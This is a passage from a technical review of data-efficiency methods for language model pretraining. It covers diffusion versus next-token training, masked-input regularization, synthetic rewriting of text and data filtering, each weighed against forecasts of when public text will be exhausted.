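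Ni and colleagues used larger models and more text. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, and varied the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. With 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, and so at least 64 epochs, diffusion overtook next-token prediction during training. With more unique text, it did not do so before the run ended. They base their claim of more than threefold data efficiency on a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens, which did about as well on benchmarks as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion.

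The crossover came earlier for larger models and later for higher-quality text. In another run, a diffusion model trained 480 times on the same 1 billion tokens scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, compared with 41% for a next-token model. The researchers also trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model moved ahead early in training on one pair of coding tests, but only near the end on another pair. They estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as a next-token model to reach its best performance.

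These crossovers all occur after far more repetition than the roughly four epochs in the exhaustion forecast. In a smaller experiment, Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained both kinds of model on 50 million tokens of simple stories. The next-token model again began to overfit sooner, after about 4.6 epochs, while the diffusion model was still improving when training stopped at 6.5.

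### What happens with a better baseline

Both 2025 comparisons used the conventional weight decay of 0.1, and their next-token models showed the usual signs of weak regularization. In Ni and colleagues' experiments on 1 billion unique tokens, enlarging the next-token model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters made it worse. Kim and colleagues had fixed the same problem in their smaller models by increasing weight decay.

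Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested stronger regularization on models with 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion unique tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six benchmarks, and the ordinary next-token model averaged 46.8%. Two changes to the next-token model each raised its average above the diffusion model's. Raising its weight decay to 0.5 brought it to just under 50%, and dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the activations in some of the network's layers during training, brought it to 51.3%.

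Xu and colleagues made their comparison at three model sizes, including the 257 million parameters mentioned earlier. The table adds their diffusion results on 100 million unique tokens to the next-token results from the section on repetition.

| Parameters | Diffusion, weak weight decay | Next-token, weak | Diffusion, strong weight decay | Next-token, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.65 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.47 |
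| 257 million | 3.60 | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.42 |
| 664 million | 3.68 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.37 |

Diffusion clearly beats next-token prediction at every model size when weight decay is weak, but falls slightly behind at every size when it is strong. Kim and colleagues' loss floor of 1.93 and exponent of 0.235 allow a rough conversion from loss to amount of training text. At 257 million parameters, switching to diffusion under weak weight decay lowers the loss from 3.88 to 3.60, which looks equivalent to training on 1.9 times as much data. Keeping next-token prediction and tuning it properly lowers the loss to 3.42, equivalent to about 3.1 times as much.

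A gain over a poorly tuned baseline can vanish once someone tunes the baseline. Readers can often spot this risk without rerunning the experiments. If the baseline gets worse as the model grows, or overfits after a few epochs, its regularization is probably too weak and the reported multiplier is probably too high.

The test was not entirely fair to diffusion either. Xu and colleagues tuned the epochs, learning rate and weight decay of the next-token models together, but gave the diffusion models the same weight decay without tuning it. The diffusion models might improve with their own settings. They also used more compute. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion recipe ran for 500 epochs, compared with 16 for the tuned next-token recipe.

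### Why a diffusion loss is only an upper bound

A next-token model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole passage, and the model's loss follows directly from that. A diffusion model can fill in the same passage in many orders, and each order may give a different probability.

Suppose a model fills in a two-token phrase. It gives the correct phrase a probability of 0.4 when it works from left to right and 0.1 when it works from right to left. If it picks the order at random, it produces the phrase with a probability of 0.25, so its true loss is 1.39. The diffusion loss averages the losses of the two orders, 0.92 and 2.30, which gives 1.61. The average of the losses can never be lower than the loss of the average probability, so the diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true loss. The size of the gap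 varies from model to model.

The closest thing to a reply from the diffusion side is *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which addresses this gap. It points out that in practice, these models fill in the token they are most confident about at each step, and that nobody uses them with a random order. Scoring the true text in the order the model would choose gives an exact probability that can be fairly compared with a next-token model's.

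Exact scoring lowers the measured loss without changing the model. At $10^{20}$ operations, the largest budget used in the fit, Wang and colleagues' curves give a diffusion loss of about 2.83 with the upper bound and 2.78 with exact scoring. The same correction of 0.05 would roughly eliminate diffusion's deficit at 257 million parameters in Xu and colleagues' table, and would put diffusion slightly ahead at 664 million, where its deficit is 0.02. The correction may not apply there, since the text, the models and the amount of repetition differed. Even if it did, it would be much too small to restore the lead that diffusion had over weakly regularized models.

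Wang and colleagues mainly study compute. An influential earlier study had found that diffusion needs about 16 times as much training compute as next-token prediction to reach the same loss. Across about 1,700 models, Wang and colleagues measured a ratio of 17.8 with the upper bound and 12.8 with exact scoring. Block diffusion, which works through the text from left to right in short blocks and uses diffusion only within each block, reduced the ratio further. With a more efficient network design, the ratio fell to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four.

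If developers split that extra compute evenly between parameters and tokens, a ratio of 12.8 requires 3.6 times as much text. Diffusion would therefore use up fresh text faster while it is available. Block diffusion reduces this penalty, but it also removes many of the masking patterns that are supposed to make diffusion data-efficient. Wang and colleagues did not test block diffusion on scarce text.

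### Masking the input of an ordinary model

Diffusion differs from next-token prediction by hiding part of the input and predicting tokens in any order. If hiding part of the input is what helps, a next-token model could do the same.

The evidence conflicts on whether masking a next-token model's inputs lets it match a diffusion model. Gao and colleagues masked inputs at random, and their next-token model scored 48.0% on average, almost the same as the full diffusion model. But Ni and colleagues found that masking 10% of the input closed only part of the gap and that heavy masking ruined the model. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from masking, but when they trained next-token models on shuffled versions of each passage, using 16 different orders brought the loss close to diffusion's. The masking results may differ because Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for each passage,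 while the other two groups used fixed rates.

Xu and colleagues asked a more useful question for someone who already has a tuned model: whether masking adds anything on top of strong weight decay. Their method, masked-input regularization, uses the loss

$$L = L_{\text{next}}(x) + \lambda\,L_{\text{next}}(\tilde{x})$$

where $L_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, $x$ is the original passage and $\tilde{x}$ is a masked copy. The model learns to predict "dawn" both from "The ferry leaves the island at" and from something like "The ___ leaves the ___ at". For each passage, the algorithm draws a masking rate between 0 and 0.5, and the masked copy counts for 0.4 times as much as the original ($\lambda = 0.4$).

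Removing parts of the input during training is meant to make memorization less reliable. A model can often recall the next word of a familiar passage from an unusual detail, such as a rare name. If that detail is sometimes missing, the model has to rely on patterns that also appear in other passages.

With 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the method lowered the average loss over five runs from 3.347 to 3.317. It helped in every run and at every model size, though by only about 0.006 at 72 million parameters. It also helped on computer code, with settings chosen for web text. Because the baseline was already well tuned and the masked version kept the baseline's settings, the gain is more believable than the 2025 diffusion results, though much smaller.

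The benchmark results are less convincing. The largest improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 55.3%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the baseline had learned nothing useful for the test and the masked model had learned little. On SciQ, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but each score had a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The SoftQ law gives an estimated multiplier of about 1.3 for very large models, which would delay exhaustion by less than four months if it held at full scale. Masking roughly doubles training compute because each step needs a second forward pass on the masked copy, but running the finished model takes no extra compute. A developer could instead use the doubled training compute to train a second model and average their outputs. Based on the rule that Kim and colleagues' ensembles follow, this would lower the loss by about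 0.11 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, but it would double the compute needed for every prediction. Masking is therefore more attractive as a small addition to other methods than as a replacement for them.

### Mixed objectives and predicting further ahead

A single model can also learn both next-token prediction and masked diffusion. In *Dual-objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) extended GPT-BERT, a hybrid they had developed for the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train the best model on a small amount of text. They divided each training batch among 256 processors and assigned each processor one of the two tasks. The trained model can generate text from left to right like a standard language model, with no extra computation.

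They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, repeating the text up to 128 times. With 128 repetitions, and so only 250 million unique tokens, the pure next-token model learned quickly but then overfitted badly, the pure diffusion model learned slowly, and the mixture avoided both problems.

The benefit of adding diffusion to next-token training depends on heavy repetition of the data. At 16 epochs or fewer, giving a sixteenth of the training to diffusion made almost no difference to a model tested in the usual left-to-right way. From about 32 epochs, models trained only on next-token prediction began to overfit, and adding diffusion helped. A forecast based on four epochs should therefore not include a gain from this method. All 50 models used a weight decay of 0.1, so stronger regularization might remove much of the benefit even at high repetition.

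BabyLM results suggest that choosing which words to hide during training can help slightly. The smallest track of the 2026 competition limits the training text to 10 million words and the model's total reading, including repeats, to 100 million. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) continued training an already strong model, but hid more of the nearby clues and counted errors only on selected words. This worked better than ordinary continued training from the same starting point. Their overall score rose from 42.02 to 42.25, the highest on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. The score averages nine measures, including how well the model's predictions match human reading times, so it can't be converted into a data-efficiency multiplier.

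Multi-token prediction changes the task less than diffusion does. At each position, the model predicts the next token and one or more tokens after it. After "The ferry", for example, it would predict both "leaves" and the "the" that follows. Predicting two tokens at each position raises the number of tasks in the seven-word sentence from 7 to 13, compared with 448 for diffusion, and the model still sees only the words to the left. The q0 recipe includes a small loss term of this kind, but its multiplier of 12 is for the whole recipe and doesn't isolate the effect of the extra token.

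## Rewriting the same text with a model

A developer can also have a language model rewrite a passage several times, then train on the rewrites together with the original. This changes the text itself, whereas masking and diffusion change how the model processes it.

### One document, many versions

A rewriter could turn "The ferry leaves the island at dawn" into any of these:

| Kind of rewrite | Result |
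|---|---|
| Paraphrase | At daybreak, the boat departs from the island. |
| Question and answer | What leaves the island at dawn? The ferry. |
| Explanation | To catch the ferry, passengers must reach the harbour before sunrise. |
| Added reasoning | The fish market on the mainland opens early, so the ferry leaves at dawn. |

Next-token prediction gives a model practice at recalling a fact only in the order in which the author wrote it. The original sentence teaches the model to predict "dawn" after "ferry", but gives it almost no practice at producing "ferry" from "dawn". Hashimoto's lecture slides, *Back to the future*, cite this weakness, called the reversal curse, as a reason models learn so little from each document in ordinary training. The question-and-answer version gives the model practice in the reverse direction. Varied wording also discourages memorization, as masking does.

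*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1.3 million tokens of articles and then answered questions about them. Training repeatedly on the articles raised its accuracy by up to 3.5%. Training on 840 million tokens of rephrasings it generated itself raised accuracy by 16.6%, with no stronger model involved.

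The fourth rewrite in the table mentions a fish market that wasn't in the original sentence, so the rewriter must have added it.

### The first large test

Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced the method for general pretraining in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They had Mistral-7B rephrase 85 billion tokens of C4 in pieces of at most 300 tokens, because rephrasing longer pieces often lost information. They then trained models of 1.3 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens, half original and half rephrased.

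The model trained on both original and rephrased text averaged 49.4% on eight general tests. A model trained for about 3.5 passes over the same 85 billion tokens, without rephrasings, averaged 47.4%. In a smaller experiment, deleting words or swapping in synonyms worked much worse than rephrasing.

Maini and colleagues claim equivalent performance with a fifth of the data, but their results can't support a precise multiplier. Doubling the original text to 170 billion tokens left the baseline's average score at 47.3%, so the baseline curve is too flat to show how much original text rephrasing replaces. Rephrasing also made the model slightly worse at predicting C4 itself, so a multiplier based on C4 loss would be below 1. The researchers argue that C4 is an unfair test because their model learned a broader mix of styles, and they report large gains on other collections of text. Those gains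 are a good reason to use rephrasing, but the result is hard to use in a forecast because the multiplier depends on the test text.

### Rewriting compared with tuned repetition

The 2026 study by Kim and colleagues has a much stronger baseline and measures loss on the original kind of text. It uses 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter student. With the number of epochs and the weight decay tuned, the baseline loss is 3.55.

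Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, which produced about 3.7 billion tokens. Training on these and the original text lowered the loss to 3.41, a multiplier of 1.48. The loss was levelling off by then, so another version would probably add little.

The researchers did better by joining related versions of a document into "megadocs". One method places all the rewrites before the original, so the student learns to predict the detailed original from looser summaries. Kim and colleagues suspect this is more useful than the reverse. This method raised the multiplier to 1.64. The other method splits the original into pieces and inserts a passage of reasoning between them, which gave a multiplier of 1.80. The model could also train on megadocs for about five times as many steps before overfitting, which explains why their advantage grew with the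 number of rewrites.

Because the baseline is tuned, these gains are in addition to the forecast's allowance for repetition. At full scale, a gain of 1.48 would delay the exhaustion of public text by about five months, and a gain of 1.80 by about eight. Rewriting also lowered the estimated limit for large ensembles by at least 0.12, while self-distillation did not, so rewriting seems to provide a benefit that averaging models does not.

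Generating 3.7 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, more than twice as many as training the student on the mixture. Developers of large models still use generated text, and Kim and colleagues cite Kimi K2, released in 2025, as one example.

### Borrowed knowledge

The student model in that study had 200 million tokens of human text. The model that rewrote the text came from the Llama 3 family, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The method saves no data if the rewriter's training text is counted too.

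The rewriter can add knowledge from its own training to the text. The prompt for the reasoning passages, which gave the highest multiplier, includes an explicit request for "any missing background knowledge". Maini and colleagues checked for such leakage by measuring whether rephrasings stayed close in meaning to their originals, and found that they did. But a check of overall similarity can easily miss a corrected fact. Their largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and it accounts for about 40% of the average improvement on the eight tests. They themselves suggest that the rewriter corrected errors in the web text.

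In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained models on educational web text with rewrites from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that had itself trained on 11 trillion tokens, including a lot of code. At $10^{22}$ operations, when rewrites made up 32% of the training text, the average over 16 kinds of text fell from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. On ordinary English web text from C4, rewrites made almost no difference (0.828 and 0.827). On code in 100 programming languages, the score fell from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounted for a third of the average improvement. Educational web pages contain little code, so much of that gain probably came from the rewriter's own training.

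Roberts and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that natural text alone would need 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture at that budget, or 12 times under another of their fits. Neither estimate is suitable for forecasting when public text will run out, because both exclude the rewriter's 11 trillion tokens.

Kim and colleagues argue that knowledge borrowed from the rewriter doesn't fully explain the gains. Their rewrites helped a 1.5-billion-parameter student more than the smaller one, even though the larger student was closer in size to the rewriter. Several studies have also found that increasing the rewriter's size beyond a certain point makes little difference. Maini and colleagues got about as good results with a 1.8-billion-parameter rewriter as with Mistral-7B. If borrowed knowledge were the main cause of the gains, one would expect larger rewriters to keep helping.

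These arguments are reasonable but not decisive. A larger student can also absorb more of what its rewriter has learned, and even a small rewriter trained on trillions of tokens has learned far more than a student trained on 200 million. The direct test is to train the rewriter only on the student's text.

### Rewriters that saw only the same text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, ran a close version of this test in three steps:

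1. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of web text and searched the collection for pairs of related documents.
2. They continued training the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. They had it write new documents from the whole collection, then trained a fresh model on the real and generated text together.

The results are looser than paraphrases. From a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines.

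The smaller experiment used 10 billion unique tokens of real text and 200 billion tokens of training. The baseline repeated the real text 20 times. The new method repeated it 12.5 times and added 75 billion generated tokens, each read once. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests rose from 47.7% to 50.0%, which is 42% of the improvement from training on 200 billion unique tokens. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion unique tokens and a trillion tokens of training, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 56.2%, which is 48% of the improvement from having 482 billion unique tokens.

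The method captured 42% of the benefit of 20 times as much text, but that doesn't make it 8 times as data-efficient, because 20 passes over the same text are already worth far more than one. The loss on held-out web text gives a better estimate of the gain in data efficiency. In the smaller experiment, it fell from 1.75 to 1.65, about half of the improvement that the fresh text gave. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition formula, the baseline would need roughly 20 billion unique tokens to match that, a multiplier of about 2. In the larger experiment, the loss fell only from 1.506 to 1.502, and the same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.2. These estimates are rough because the formula comes from other text and the published results are rounded. But the drop from 2 to 1.2 is a reason not to assume that the smaller experiment's result would hold at trillions of tokens.

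Roberts and colleagues also tested rewriters trained on the student's own text. Each rewriter was the same size as its student, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, and was trained for one pass over the same 5 billion tokens. Such a model can't follow instructions, so they also showed it 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a much stronger model. These examples could pass on some of the stronger model's knowledge, but they amount to only 0.14% of the text.

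At every size, the best mixture beat the best model trained on natural text alone. The best 3-billion-parameter run trained on the natural text about 4.7 times and on 58 billion tokens of rewrites once, reaching about 1.165 bits per byte. Using the same compute for 24 passes over the natural text gave 1.512, because the model overfitted badly. That run's best checkpoint scored 1.241, which is a much fairer comparison.

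Even so, the baseline looks weak. It began to overfit after three passes, and the researchers had tuned its settings on a small model trained on fresh text. The Stanford group had earlier found that strong weight decay makes 8 or 16 passes useful. Nobody has yet compared a same-corpus rewriter with a baseline tuned that carefully, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain.

### Data efficiency or new data

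Researchers disagree about whether to count rewriting as data efficiency. Maini and colleagues count only the real tokens, arguing that rephrasing the same document many times adds no knowledge to a corpus. Hashimoto similarly compares rephrasing to data augmentation in computer vision, where developers crop or blur a photograph to get more training from it but don't consider the altered copy a new photograph.

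By contrast, Villalobos and colleagues' 2024 exhaustion forecast lists synthetic data separately from data efficiency, as another way to continue after public text runs out. That classification makes sense when the generator adds material of its own. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* avoids this by ruling out a stronger teacher, a constraint that *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) summarizes as "distillation is forbidden".

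A forecast should count each unique human token used by the rewriter or the student only once. Suppose that the largest run trains on all 100 trillion usable tokens, and its rewriter is an older model trained on 50 trillion of them. The total is still 100 trillion, so any improvement from rewriting is a real gain in data efficiency. But the rewriter has not trained on any public text that the student lacks. Gains that came from such extra text should therefore shrink as training sets approach the whole stock, and the same-corpus experiments are the better guide to the gains that will remain.

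### Loss of diversity

Rewritten text usually has fewer typos, odd formats and personal styles than web text, so a model trained on too much of it becomes worse at predicting what people write. Mixing in the original text is the main protection against this.

Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites, without the real text, were much worse at predicting many kinds of writing, including old books and online discussions. But when the rewrites were in question-and-answer form, accuracy on general tests barely changed (48.2% without real text and 48.4% with it), so someone relying on benchmarks alone could easily miss the damage.

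In the megadocs study, with two rewrites per document, adding a separate stream of real text lowered the loss from 3.521 to 3.456. This drop was about 70% of the method's total gain over the baseline. Roberts and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.264 bits per byte when trained only on rewrites, worse than the 1.241 from natural text alone and far worse than the best mixture of the two.

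The best proportion of rephrased text depends on the training budget. Roberts and colleagues report that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found the best results with about 30% rephrased text. In their own same-corpus experiments with the largest model, the best share rose from 13% on the smallest budget to 71% on the largest, because further passes over the natural text were becoming less useful. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes updating the rewriter whenever the student model stops improving, and rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and covering what the student has yet to learn.

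Checking generated text for duplicates doesn't catch factual errors. Only 0.8% of Yang and colleagues' generated documents were near-duplicates, about the same as for real text. But 15.1% contained factual errors in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

The danger is greater when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Maini and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who found that several such rounds harmed performance, and Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), who found that variety could collapse after more than five. The rewriting experiments described here avoid this by using one round and keeping the human text. Avoiding it will become harder as generated text spreads across the web. Roberts and colleagues discarded every page collected in 2023 or later to keep most generated text out of their "natural" text, but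 a developer who needs all the public text can't do the same.

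## Selecting examples, and when discarding text saves text

In selection, a developer scores every document in a pool, keeps the best and discards the rest, whereas rewriting produces more versions of each document. A model can often learn as much from the smaller set, and papers tend to describe this as needing less data. But the developer has to collect the whole pool to find the best tenth of it, so selection may greatly reduce the number of training tokens without reducing the amount of text that must be collected.

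### Why random examples give diminishing returns

Most of the theory comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), which studies the perceptron, a simple model that separates points into two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" boundary determines the correct labels, and a "student" is trained to find that boundary from labelled examples.

Suppose the student is already close. Only points in the narrow gap between the two boundaries can correct it, and the share of random points that land in the gap equals the student's error rate, $\varepsilon$. If each of those points removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, then

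$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{d\alpha} = -c\,\varepsilon \times \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{c\,\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per parameter and $c$ is a constant. This rough argument gives the same power law that Sorscher and colleagues derive more carefully. Halving the error takes twice as many examples, because more and more of them confirm what the student already knows.

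If someone could pick every example from the gap, each would be useful and one factor of $\varepsilon$ would disappear:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{d\alpha} = -c\,\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \propto e^{-c\,\alpha}$$

The error would then fall exponentially, with each new batch of examples cutting it by the same fraction.

In practice nobody knows where the teacher's boundary is, so researchers briefly train another model, the probe, and use it to rank the examples. An example is easy if it lies far on the correct side of the probe's boundary, and hard if it lies close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Keeping the hard examples works best when data is plentiful, since the student can learn the easy ones from a small sample. With little data, it is better to keep the easy examples because they show roughly where the boundary runs, while a few hard examples mostly lead the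 student to overfit unusual cases.

Keeping a fixed share of the examples helps only for a while, after which the error follows the ordinary power law again. To stay on the exponential curve, the developer has to keep a smaller share as the pool grows. The ranking also has to be very accurate. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

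The exponential curve includes only the examples the student trains on. The pool they are selected from has to grow faster than the selected set, so the theory predicts that training will take less compute, but not that less data will be needed overall.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers. The error fell faster than a power law in the number of images kept, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best images to keep changed from easy to hard as the starting set grew. But most of the scoring methods they compared did poorly on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The best ones allowed a model to train on 80% of the images with about the same accuracy as on all of them, which reduces the computation in each epoch by a fifth but doesn't produce a better model.

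*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes the larger claim, arguing that methods that score examples generally fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, and so cannot beat the power law. If that is right, the exponential gains cannot be achieved, because they depend on keeping only a small share of the data.

### The best tenth of a pool

Suppose 100 trillion usable tokens exist, about the exhaustion forecast's figure before accounting for repetition. A filter picks out the best 10 trillion, and a model learns as much from each of these as from two tokens drawn at random.

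By selecting examples, a developer with enough compute to process only 10 trillion tokens gets the benefit of 20 trillion. This saves compute rather than text. With twice the compute, the developer could have trained on 20 trillion random tokens from the same pool, and most of the pool would still be unused.

The comparison changes for a developer with enough compute to train on all the text. The values in the table come from applying Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition formula, with $R^{*} = 15.4$, to both sets. A run's value is the number of fresh, randomly chosen tokens that would be equally useful. All figures are in trillions of tokens.

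| Tokens processed | Value of the best 10 trillion, repeated | Value of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 75 | 40 |
| 100 | 156 | 100 |
| 200 | 238 | 197 |
| 400 | 304 | 373 |

Training on 400 trillion tokens takes 40 passes over the best tenth of the pool, but only four over the whole pool. At that scale, the filter that doubled the value of a small run gives a worse result than no filter. If repeated text loses its value faster, with $R^{*} = 2.9$, the whole pool already gives a better result at 100 trillion tokens.

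Selection makes limited text go further only if it produces a better model from the same pool than training without selection. A fair test therefore uses the same pool for both methods, with repetition allowed and tuning done for each, but few studies meet all these conditions.

### Choosing web text by difficulty or variety

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, started with 7.6 billion tokens of web text, from which they had already removed repetitive and otherwise poor pages. They ranked passages by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss, which is low when the scoring model predicted the passage well. They then trained 124-million-parameter models on different parts of the ranking, each for 33 billion tokens in total. A model trained on the full pool passed through it about 4.4 times, and a model trained on half of it passed through that half about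 8.7 times.

Keeping the middle 50% of the ranking worked best, lowering perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with using everything. Keeping the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%, and training on the easiest passages gave the worst results.

A 0.97% drop in perplexity is a drop of about 0.01 in loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that is equivalent to training on roughly 10% more fresh text, which would delay exhaustion by about six weeks. This figure needs no large correction for repetition because the baseline was trained on its text about as many times as the forecast assumes.

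At 1.5 billion parameters, perplexity improved by up to 1.5%, but these models had a budget of only one pass over the full pool. Randomly discarding text also sometimes beat using all of it. There is no good reason for that to help, so part of the 1.5% may be noise.

The scoring model also matters. The best results came from a 52-billion-parameter scorer trained on far more text than the pool contained. Selecting with it gave perplexities 2.2% lower than the best result with a 124-million-parameter scorer, so selection with the small scorer did worse than no selection.

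Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *D4*, selected for variety. Their method has two stages:

1. A small language model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. The method groups similar documents and removes near-copies, such as advertisements made from one template, which leaves 75% of the pool.
2. It groups the remaining documents again and discards those closest to the centre of each group. Sorscher and colleagues had used the same measure to find easy images.

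In the best-known test, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion selected tokens matched the baseline's final perplexity with 20% fewer training steps, and finished with 2% higher accuracy on 16 tasks. But the method selected those tokens from a pool of about 400 billion, while the baseline took 100 billion at random. The baseline could have used more text from the same pool, so the method saved compute rather than text.

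A smaller test used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a fixed pool of 40 billion tokens. One pass over the whole pool gave a perplexity of 16.27 on text from outside general web crawls. Two passes over a random half gave 16.39, and two passes over a half chosen by D4 gave 16.10. The improvement from D4 over using the whole pool is again about 0.01 in loss, which is the gain the Chinchilla formula predicts from roughly 11% more text.

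Even this figure is probably too high for a forecast. The baseline read its text only once, and selection always made the models worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Tirumala and colleagues found that these test pages closely resemble the typical documents that D4 removes, so they consider loss on web text a poor guide to ability. In their runs, it had a slightly negative relationship with benchmark accuracy. Measured by that loss, though, the data-efficiency multiplier would be below 1.

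### Classifiers that recognize good text

Developers now rely heavily on classifiers, small models trained to tell good documents from bad ones. DataComp-LM, a public project for comparing filters, began with 240 trillion tokens of raw web text. Its main training set, DCLM-Baseline, contains the 3.8 trillion that remained after rule-based cleaning, the removal of duplicates and a final selection by classifier.

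Better-filtered corpora have greatly reduced the compute that small models need, but large models may need more text than strict filters leave. Training for four epochs on DCLM-Baseline is about as useful as training on 14 trillion fresh tokens, short of the 21 trillion that a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would use.

In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeating text can make up for what strict filtering discards. They compared RefinedWeb, a set of cleaned web text, with DCLM-Baseline, the 10% of that text ranked highest by a classifier. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and processed 252 billion tokens. Training ten times on DCLM-Baseline text gave a better average result across 22 tasks than training once on ten times as much RefinedWeb text.

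The result depended on stronger weight decay. With the usual setting, ten epochs scored 0.489, compared with 0.550 for one epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523, which moved it above RefinedWeb.

This is the best evidence that strict selection can get more from a fixed pool, because the filtered set came entirely from RefinedWeb. But the RefinedWeb model trained on its text only once. With four times the compute, it could have made four passes, while the filtered set would have needed 40. Fang and colleagues expect RefinedWeb to produce the better model when text is much scarcer than compute.

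Selection can also involve choosing how many copies of each document to include. When Fang and colleagues had to build a 138-billion-token training set from a sample of only 280 billion tokens, increasing the number of copies gradually with document quality worked better than keeping one copy of each top document and dropping the rest.

Some reports use carefully filtered text but provide no evidence about the effect of selection. In *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026), a 135-million-parameter model trained on about 13 billion tokens reaches 87% of the average score of SmolLM-135M, which trained on 600 billion. Random guessing would score about 0.29 on the same six tests, and the model's margin above that is 67% of SmolLM's. Li describes the ratio as purely descriptive, and there is no matching model trained on unfiltered text to show what the filtering contributed.

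### Why the best filter loosens as compute grows

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied the trade-off between data quality and repetition in training CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A standard filter kept the best 10% of a pool of 128 million pairs. Filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5% when the models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats. Beyond about 450 million samples, or about 35 passes over the selected pairs, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better.

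They explain this by giving each part of the pool its own learning curve. The error after $n$ samples is $a n^{b} + d$, where a more negative $b$ means more useful data. Each time the model repeats the data, $b$ moves closer to zero:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier passes and $\tau$ is the number of passes after which the data is half as useful. By the fourth pass over the best tenth of the pool, the model was learning less than from a first pass over the third-best tenth. Based on these curves, the best choice was the top 10% up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

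For language models, the best filter may become less strict as training compute grows, even when no text is repeated. Mizrahi and colleagues, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained for a single epoch. The best share to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to 30% at $10^{23}$. They suggest that small models need cleaner text, while large ones can learn from noisier but more varied text.

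Mizrahi and colleagues compared only four filtering rates (3%, 10%, 30% and no filtering). In their fitted rule, the best share of data to keep grows as compute to the power of 0.25, which would raise it from 3% to only about 17% over that range of compute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend in a similar experiment after allowing for noise, and attributes the disagreement to extrapolation by Mizrahi and colleagues. The evidence that filtering should loosen as compute grows is therefore stronger for repeated data than for single-epoch training.

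Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared training on filtered and unfiltered web text. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw DataComp-LM pool. The loosest filter kept 50% of the text, a filter for English kept 28%, and the full DCLM-Baseline process kept 2%. For each set, they varied the model size, the number of training steps and the weight decay to find the lowest loss, regardless of the compute required.

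At 15 million parameters, models trained on the raw pool never matched the loss of those trained on most of the filtered sets. From 330 million parameters upwards, the raw pool gave a lower loss than all five filtered sets after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The loss was averaged over three collections of fairly clean or educational English text, so the models trained on raw text were better even at predicting clean text. DCLM-Baseline left extremely few tokens, about 14 million, but the English filter left about 189 million and still gave a higher loss than the raw pool.

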